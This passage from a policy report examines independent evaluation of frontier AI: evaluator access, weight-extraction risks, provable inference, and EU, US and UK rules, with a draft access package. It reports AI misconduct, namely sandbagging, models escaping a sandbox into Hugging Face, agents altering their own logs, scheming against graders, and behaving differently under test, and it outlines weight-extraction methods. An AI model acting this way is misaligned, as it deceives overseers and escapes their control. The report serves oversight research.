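| Reading weights, activations and design | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Reconstruction; bypassing safeguards; use as a weapon; stolen credentials |
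| Training data | Reconstruction; accidental exposure | Tampering; use as a weapon; stolen credentials |
| Computers that run the model | Stolen credentials; lingering access | Theft of the model; tampering; use as a weapon; accidental exposure |
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing safeguards | Theft of the model; use as a weapon; stolen credentials; lingering access |
| The developer's test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction; bypassing safeguards; stolen credentials |
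| Tools and software around the model | Lingering access | Bypassing safeguards |
| System settings | None | Bypassing safeguards; accidental exposure; stolen credentials; lingering access |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access, and queries and test results the least risky overall. By the ratings in their own matrix, though, system settings look at least as safe. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix doesn't include estimates of how likely a breach is or how much damage it would do. It also covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators.

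Some of the categories are too broad to determine what access an evaluator should get. One row combines reading activations with reading weights, but only the weights give a thief a working copy of the model. Another combines fine-tuning with unlimited power to alter a model. Tampering is most dangerous when the altered model is then deployed to the public. A developer can avoid that by letting evaluators fine-tune a separate copy on its own servers and deleting the copy afterwards. Fine-tuning restored the hidden abilities of deliberately underperforming models, so the high rating is a reason to isolate the copy rather than refuse access.

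### Secure rooms, limited interfaces and vetting

A developer can let evaluators see its secrets on its own premises or laptops, with software that blocks copying and records what they open. Lawyers use a similar method in software disputes, where the other side's experts often have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection. Evaluators may have to travel and do without their usual software. The developer has to provide equipment and supervision, and no developer has published what the arrangement costs.

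Not letting the evaluator keep a copy of the records reduces the risk that the evaluator will lose them, but it makes a later recount difficult and leaves a skeptic wondering whether the developer showed the evaluator everything. As a partial solution, the evaluator can take away a hash of the records, which is a short string calculated from their contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. If critics later dispute the findings, another evaluator can check that the stored records still match the hash. But the developer could still delete the records unless a contract or law required it to keep them.

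A developer can give evaluators access to activations without releasing the weights by building a query interface. The evaluator sends a prompt and names a layer, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the values from that layer. If the layer has 8,192 values per token and each takes two bytes, 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens would come to about 49 gigabytes, which is manageable. In the lie-detection experiment described earlier, one layer provided most of the benefit of deeper access.

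Returning values from many layers would be riskier. Parts of a language model multiply the incoming values by a fixed table of weights. If an interface returned the values on both sides of such a step, an evaluator could work out the table with ordinary algebra from about 8,192 suitable tokens, which might take only nine or ten transcripts. Even word probabilities can reveal weights, and in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Developers should therefore limit which layers an evaluator can combine. They could also run the evaluator's detector on their own servers and return only its scores, although that would reveal the detector to the developer. With either method, the evaluator still has to trust that the results came from the right model.

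Developers can also vet the people they admit. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators' staff, assessing an organization's security before it gets access, and making credentials expire automatically. An evaluator with an eight-day testing window doesn't have time for vetting, so it needs to happen in advance. Vetting might keep out a spy, but it wouldn't have prevented METR's March incident, where a legitimate employee made a mistake. A developer that controls the vetting could also use it to exclude critics.

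A cooling-off period would make evaluators wait before joining a rival or examining its secrets. If they had to wait six months after an assessment like METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, each could spend only 11 of every 37 weeks on such work, and an organization would need more than three times as many people to do the same amount. Courts might also refuse to enforce a ban on joining a rival, because California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The FDA has no general ban on reviewers joining drug companies and relies instead on a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave. That approach seems more practical for AI evaluators, although they would still remember what they had learned.

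### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who uses an API normally can't tell whether the developer has substituted a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check. Its prototype, FlashProve, uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. Each reply comes with a proof that a model with those weights produced it. The evaluator checks the proof against the fingerprint without learning anything about the weights.

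The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that creating the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes, and that the fingerprint then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 to 21 seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

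Producing the proofs still takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. At 110 tokens a second, one chip would need about five days to prove a single hacking attempt of 50 million tokens, the larger of AISI's budgets. Evaluators could save money by waiting until they had the replies and then requesting proofs for a random sample, if the developer kept what it needed to produce the proofs. If a developer had used a different model for a tenth of the replies, 40 random checks would have a better than 98% chance of exposing it.

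Methods that need less computation may be good enough for some purposes. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that, in a test on a much smaller model, ran about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method its authors knew of, though its guarantees are not identical. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from the research group FAR.AI, suggests that current methods can prove which version of a model is running, and that developers have their own reason to want this because it would help them detect tampering.

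FlashProve isn't ready for routine use. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of its main security properties, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise the paper, the proofs and the working code all match. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it.

A working version could show whether an evaluator tested the same weights the public later received. The developer would have to use one fingerprint for both, and any further training would change it. But the fingerprint covers only the weights, so a developer could still change the safety filters around them. It also can't show whether the evaluator tried hard enough, or whether the developer has a more dangerous model it didn't submit.

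### Keeping test questions from the developer

Evaluators have secrets to protect as well. A developer that knows the questions in a dangerous-capability test can train its next model to fail them without making the model less dangerous. A drug sponsor already knows how its trial will measure success, since it wrote the protocol, but it can't train patients' bodies to respond to the drug. The closest equivalent to secret test questions in drug regulation is an inspector's choice of which patient charts to check, because the inspector learns more if the clinic can't predict it.

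Some developers agree not to keep an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator has to trust them to honor the agreement. The security measures Hurel and colleagues recommend make the problem worse, because they include logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries. A developer can't inspect every query for signs of theft without also learning the test. As a compromise, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only if there were evidence of misuse.

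Another possibility is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer loads its weights, the evaluator loads its questions, and only the agreed results come out. This could protect both the weights and the questions. But in 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from such environments with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs the test in its own data center. Long tests with many tools would also be hard to debug if neither side could see what went wrong.

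### What to withhold from evaluators and what from the public

The risk of theft justifies refusing to give evaluators a copy of the weights, but it is a much weaker reason to stop them from using, fine-tuning or examining a model on the developer's computers. Developers are also justified in limiting access to customers' private conversations, since evaluators can do most of their work without them, just as the FDA can usually judge a drug without knowing patients' names. Evaluators should likewise be able to keep their unused test questions from the developer.

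An evaluator may need to know a company's training methods and how it allocates computing power to judge how quickly its models will improve. Rivals could benefit from reading these details in a public report, but that danger mostly disappears if only a few vetted evaluators read them on company hardware. The same is true of the danger from instructions for making weapons and effective ways to defeat safeguards. Companies therefore have good reason to limit publication and the number of evaluators who see this information, but not to exclude evaluators altogether.

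Poor test results, abandoned tests and an evaluator's negative conclusions rarely justify either kind of limit, even though they may hurt a company's reputation or sales, as an FDA rejection letter does. If publishing the full result would help an attacker, the developer can remove the dangerous details, mark where it removed them and explain why, and the evaluator can still publish the conclusion.

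## What law and government programs require today

As of December 2026, developers mostly decide what to withhold from evaluators, because few laws in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom override them. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. California and New York have passed laws that make developers describe their outside testing but don't require any, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give outside reviewers much more access. The White House's review program and the British government's tests depend on developers' consent.

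| Program | Binding? | Who gets access | To what | For how long | Penalty for refusal | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | No set length | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish the evaluation |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Qualified outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access to the model and information | 20 business days, as an example | None under the code itself | Summaries, where needed |
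| California SB 53 | Yes | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | None; up to $1 million for breaking other duties | Safety framework; report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | None; up to $3 million for breaking other duties | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | An independent auditor | Evidence that the developer follows its own framework | Annual audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audit results |
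| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not law | Auditors; for the biggest developers, licensed verifiers too | Records, staff, systems and other necessary information | Annual audits; continuous verification | Up to $1 million a day | Summary and redacted report |
| White House review framework | Voluntary | The federal government | Unpublished | A 30-day window | None known | Not even the framework |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator | No terms reported | No terms reported | None | No terms reported |
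| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | The institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Three to eight days in documented cases | None | No fixed rule |

### The European Commission's power to demand a model

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules took effect.

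The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. In either case, the developer must provide access through an API or other technical means by a deadline the Commission sets. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can order the developer to fix it, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

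A developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million for refusing access, or about eleven days' turnover. That is a significant penalty, but a company might still prefer it to an evaluation that it expected to shut it out of the European market.

The act does not specify exactly what the access covers. It mentions source code but not helpful-only versions, fine-tuning or activations. "Other technical means" probably includes all three, but a developer could dispute that in court. It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power yet.

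The act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, and following the code of practice is one way to show that they have. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a new model unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or unless they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time, so a shorter test doesn't automatically break the code.

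After release, signatories are also supposed to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these terms, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the act, but it can propose its own way to comply.

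### California and New York: disclosure without access

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.

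A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. But the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises every evaluator 20 business days in its framework breaks the law if it allows only three. This requirement makes voluntary promises more reliable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

The law does address two of a skeptic's other doubts by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and by requiring them to describe and justify any redactions to required documents and keep the redacted information for five years. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in each day.

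SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, who could reveal facts that a developer has kept from its evaluators. Employees who handle safety incidents can tell the state attorney general about a serious danger, and the developer can't punish them for it. The protection covers employees, so it probably doesn't extend to an outside evaluator working at the company under contract.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act uses California's language on frameworks and transparency reports, including the parts about third parties. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to add reporting requirements, so New York could require more than California. The legislature originally passed the act with an audit requirement similar to the one Illinois later adopted. NYU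 Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was removed after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

### Which incidents developers must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services. New York will give them 72 hours. Both states require a report to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

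The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under the law, a loss of control over a model or a theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

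Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

Even when developers have to report an incident, the public may learn little about it. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. California's emergency office also sees less than the FDA, which has data on every patient and can judge for itself which harms matter. The office depends largely on developers to report the incidents they think meet the definition, although members of the public can also report incidents they learn about.

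### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, these developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It also sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

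The auditor must check whether a developer is following its own framework. Suppose the framework says that staff will give each new model one attempt at each of fifty hacking tasks. An auditor with the test logs can check whether they did, and might discover that they ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score. But if one attempt is too weak a test, the developer can still pass the audit. An FDA inspector also checks whether a clinic followed its protocol, but other FDA staff judge whether the protocol was any good.

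### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would address that weakness for the biggest companies. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). LegiScan listed no later action as of September. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the next Congress would have to start again with a new one.

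It would create two kinds of outside review. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could forbid copying or taking notes, which would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

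Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the company follows them. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the standard FDA reviewers apply to a drug. Verification would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

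The verifier could ask for unredacted material at any time, and any security restrictions would have to be narrowly tailored to protecting secrets. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access, such as having only four days with a model.

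The developer would then publish the report with redactions, describing each one and giving a reason for it. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. Officials could also see the full report and the evidence behind it, which both the developer and the verifier would have to keep for at least five years.

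The bill is less clear about how much of the simpler annual audits officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress would need to resolve this, because officials with only the redacted version couldn't tell whether the redactions were justified.

A company that refused to give a verifier access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. If the developer challenged the order at a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify it.

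The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Developers would have one set of rules, but states couldn't require audits of their own if federal officials were slow to license verifiers or enforce the act.

### The White House's secret framework and public accord

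The federal government already tests some models by agreement. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, President Trump signed an order that led to a broader framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The administration finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it.

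The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that a planned mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one, and that collaboration replaced formal authority to evaluate models. The White House showed the review framework to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights. More than 25 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to ask for its release. They argued that secrecy favors the biggest companies because only they know what the review involves. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for disclosure of the framework and the legal authority behind it.

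One argument for keeping some of the framework secret is that an attacker could learn from a detailed version what the government doesn't check. The Next Web calls this the strongest argument available to the administration, which hadn't made it publicly. But the White House could publish who conducts the review, how long it takes and what access it involves without revealing any test questions. The FDA publishes its review timetable and the required contents of an application, but doesn't tell clinics which patient charts an inspector will examine.

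On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of independent directors oversee everything. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later.

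The accord fits on one page, plus signatures, so it can't settle much about access. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Mascellino and Basu, 2026) mentions no terms on what the outside auditor may see, for how long, or what it may publish. A company could hire an auditor, show it written policies for two days, and reasonably say that it had kept its word.

### Britain's institute and Mythos 5.1

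The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. When Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the Institute (AISI) could not require it to do so. Ticong reports that the decision worried officials in AISI and elsewhere in the British government. They feared that American developers were becoming protectionist and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), that only the US government would get to review the most capable models.

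Anthropic hadn't publicly explained why it skipped the British tests when The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* covered the dispute. A British test might have seemed less urgent because Anthropic had released the model only to approved partners, but it had let American organizations test the same model. Pressure from the White House is another plausible reason, since the White House asked later that month for other models to be kept from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). However, OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra.

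Anthropic left out AISI but gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. The day after the dispute became public, it also promised METR wide-ranging access. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave out AISI, but it didn't have to give one.

### The case for voluntary review, and the reply

Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Earlier that day he had promised not to "stifle" AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On this view, developers that have agreed to checks don't need a regulator to impose them, and a slow or badly designed mandate could hold back a valuable technology.

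The best evidence for voluntary review is that it has sometimes worked well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were also voluntary, and no American law in force would have given METR similar access. A developer that trusts its evaluators may also explain things that a legal demand would not cover, because officials have to know that something exists before they can ask for it.

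Critics say that developers can withdraw voluntary access at any time. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, told Mission Local that AI safety should work like national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens. Amodei called the accord only "a start," though he signed it for Anthropic.

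Critics of voluntary access have the better argument about reliability, since a company with something to hide can decline. But California's binding law gives evaluators no access, so a mandatory rule helps them only if it requires access.

### Closest to the FDA

Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act gives officials the powers closest to the FDA's. They can demand access to a model, test it themselves, punish a refusal and take the model off the market. But FDA reviewers receive patient-level data with every application, while the Commission must first decide to investigate a particular model. The European drug regulator also has to request patient-level data, and for years it rarely did.

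The FRONTIER Act would go further in some ways. It would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, much as the FDA made GlaxoSmithKline commission a recount of the heart attacks in its rosiglitazone trial. It would also guarantee that the evidence behind the verifiers' reports was kept for such a check. However, unlike a drug sponsor, the developer would choose its reviewer from among the licensed verifiers.

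The FDA requires a sponsor to report every study, including those it abandoned. Neither the EU act nor the American bill has an equivalent rule. A Commission official or a licensed verifier could ask for all of a developer's test runs, but would first have to suspect that some were missing. Neither the act nor the bill specifies how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, or which version they must test.

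The largest difference is that a new drug stays off the market while its review is unfinished, whereas the Commission or the Commerce Department would have to act to stop a model's release. The Commerce Department would also need to find an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither law would automatically have made Anthropic wait for Apollo to reach a conclusion before releasing Claude Opus 4.6.

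## Writing a minimum access requirement

The EU's AI Act lets officials demand access to a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let licensed verifiers do the same, but neither specifies in detail how much access is enough. Drafters can borrow much of that detail from drug regulation, though models differ from drugs in ways that matter for testing.

### Where the drug comparison holds and fails

The comparison holds best for rules that deal with companies' incentives, because these rules don't depend on the product being a chemical. A sponsor must report every trial because reviewers can't notice that a trial is missing if they never heard of it, and the same is true of test runs of an AI model. FDA inspectors choose which charts to read because a dishonest clinic would choose the flattering ones. A drug stays off the market until its sponsor has made the case for it, so the sponsor gains little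 by withholding evidence from reviewers.

An AI evaluator also has an advantage over the FDA because it can often rerun a test in days, whereas repeating the Ketek safety study would have meant recruiting another 24,000 patients. But the evaluator still needs the developer's records to find out about earlier results.

The comparison is weaker after approval. A sponsor needs the FDA's agreement before making a major change to how it manufactures an approved drug, but AI developers can usually update their models, filters and tools whenever they like. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed its evaluation last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and its safety settings, and let the finding lapse when a condition no longer holds. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed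 on how large a change must be to count.

AI testing also has few agreed endpoints (the outcomes a study measures). Duke's researchers could recount the heart attacks in RECORD because the trial already had a definition of a heart attack. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, acknowledged that a lack of technical standards can make evaluators' study designs inconsistent. According to AISI, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on best practice only in 2026. An access requirement therefore can't just specify a standard test for evaluators to run.

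Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. Patients also react to being in a trial, but researchers can give both groups identical-looking pills, so the reaction affects both groups alike. An evaluator has no such comparison group, because they need to know how the model acts when nobody is testing it.

### What the leading proposals ask for

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. These measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, unlike AL1 to AL3, described earlier, which measure access. The costs are loose estimates.

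| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; chain of thought; word probabilities; filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
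| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came fairly close to AAL-2, with staff interviews, computing records and scores for unreleased models. But auditors at that level are supposed to rerun some of the developer's tests, and METR didn't run the unreleased models.

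The two lower levels offer little protection against forgery. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. An FDA inspector who compares charts with reported data doesn't make that assumption.

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published its own list of what outsiders need to investigate an AI agent's misbehavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. It also wants them to get complete transcripts or the environments the agents worked in, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes.

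For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. That would probably be the most expensive request on the list, because it requires repeating some of the training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to start assessing models during training. Its July 2026 post *We need 3rd party training run assessments* is about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. A model that is learning to scheme may show signs of it partway through training, while it is still bad at hiding, but none by the end. The post describes this as more likely than not if scheming arises at all, but expresses uncertainty and acknowledges that nobody yet knows the right way to test for it.

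Apollo proposes that evaluators could test checkpoints from the middle of training, inspect the training data, or review the decisions staff made when something went wrong. For example, staff might notice a model reasoning about how to fool its grader and respond by training it on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned to change what it writes but not how it behaves. Only a record of the decisions would show how often staff had made such fixes.

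Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents without the company's consent. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Investigations would open only after clearly defined triggers and stay limited to the incident, and some confidential information would have legal protection. The body's powers would let investigators obtain what they need, as described in the three other proposals, even from an unwilling company.

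### A draft package

The ten-item package below is original to this report. It combines parts of the four proposals with practices from drug regulation, and nobody has tried or endorsed it. As first drafted, it applies to a model that a developer is about to release. It is meant to provide the least access that would address all six doubts about a published result.

| Item | Doubt it addresses | Main cost | Cheaper substitute |
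|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the model's identity | The released model differs from the tested one | Computing power for cryptographic proofs | Compare the two models' word probabilities on the same prompts |
| Helpful-only version | The test was weak because the model refused | Risk of dangerous transcripts leaking; making the version if none exists | Developer runs the evaluator's tasks and returns full transcripts |
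| Control of elicitation | The testers didn't try hard enough | Engineering support; an isolated copy to fine-tune | Developer tests the model with settings the evaluator chooses |
| Complete run logs, including discarded runs | False records, missing results or slanted analysis | Storage, and time to read the logs | A numbered list of all runs, plus a random sample of logs |
| Internal results | Missing results or slanted analysis | Protecting confidential material | A signed statement that no internal result conflicts with the published ones |
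| Guaranteed window and compute budget | The test was too small or too rushed | Computing power and possible delay | Start with an early checkpoint and repeat the main tests on the final one |
| Right to question staff | Bad conduct of the test, or missing results | Employees' time | Signed written answers from whoever did the work |
| Unannounced spot checks | False records | Disruption and supervision | Same-day delivery of logs that the evaluator picks remotely |
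| Disclosure of redactions | Somebody edited the report | Very little | One statement on whether the cuts affected the conclusions |
| Penalty for refusal | The developer withheld whatever looked worst | A regulator that can impose penalties and hear appeals | Public notice of each refusal |

To identify the model, the developer would publish a fingerprint of the weights it gave the evaluator and disclose whether the released model has the same fingerprint. A fingerprint takes little computation, but it doesn't prove that the model the public uses has those weights. A full cryptographic proof still takes too much computation for everyday use. Comparing the two models' word probabilities gives weaker evidence, but could catch a careless substitution. Brundage and colleagues include a similar statistical check at AAL-2.

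Under the item on elicitation, the evaluator would choose the prompts, tools, number of attempts and token limit, and could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the developer's computers. The evaluator would have to report scores at several token limits. If a model solves 4 of 50 tasks with 2 million tokens, 9 with 10 million and 15 with 50 million, readers can see that the score was still rising when testing stopped.

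The log requirement needs a number for every run, assigned when the run starts. If the list jumps from run 30 to run 32, the evaluator knows to ask about run 31. If staff assigned the numbers afterwards, they could leave out a bad run and number the rest without a gap. The FDA gets a similar benefit from seeing many trial protocols before there are any results. The logs also need protection from the models, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own logs. In October 2026, METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure.

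The right to question staff would let the evaluator choose whom to interview and would let them talk without a manager present. Signed written answers take less time, but a lawyer can edit them, and the evaluator can't follow up when someone hesitates.

For the spot checks, the evaluator would pick 25 runs at random from the numbered list, without warning, and read the original records that day. If a developer had altered a tenth of its records, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one altered record. If it had altered one in a hundred, the chance would be 22%. Small spot checks therefore deter widespread forgery better than they find an occasional forged record. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for AAL-4, but reading 25 logs is far less demanding than those inspections.

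The item on redactions would also require a list of the evaluator's requests that the developer refused. A report can be free of redactions because the developer never let the evaluator see anything sensitive.

A fine for refusal may not be enough, because a company might rather pay it than publish a bad result. Financial auditors can draw unfavorable conclusions when a client withholds evidence without a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. Under the draft, a developer that refuses to provide a helpful-only model for biological tests would have to treat the model as though it had crossed the danger threshold and apply the required safeguards. A developer that expected its model to pass could then save money by cooperating.

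### How many runs the compute budget has to cover

Evaluators often want to show that a model rarely does something, such as trying to disable its monitoring. If it fails this way in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none occur, the usual 95% standard rules out any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. After 300 runs without a failure, the highest rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

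Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many runs. The table assumes that each run lasts two hours and costs $10, the average for AISI's hacking runs capped at 50 million tokens. Four weeks is the EU code's 20 business days, and the tests also run at night and on weekends.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time with five runs at once | Simultaneous runs needed to finish in four weeks | Cost |
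|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 days | 1 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 days | 9 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 499 days | 90 | $300,000 |

These figures are for one scenario. An evaluator with eight days and a limit of five simultaneous runs could complete 480 runs, which would rule out a rate above about 0.6% but leave no time for another scenario. The evaluator would need about 90 simultaneous runs and $300,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1% for ten scenarios in four weeks. The low end of the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit is also $300,000.

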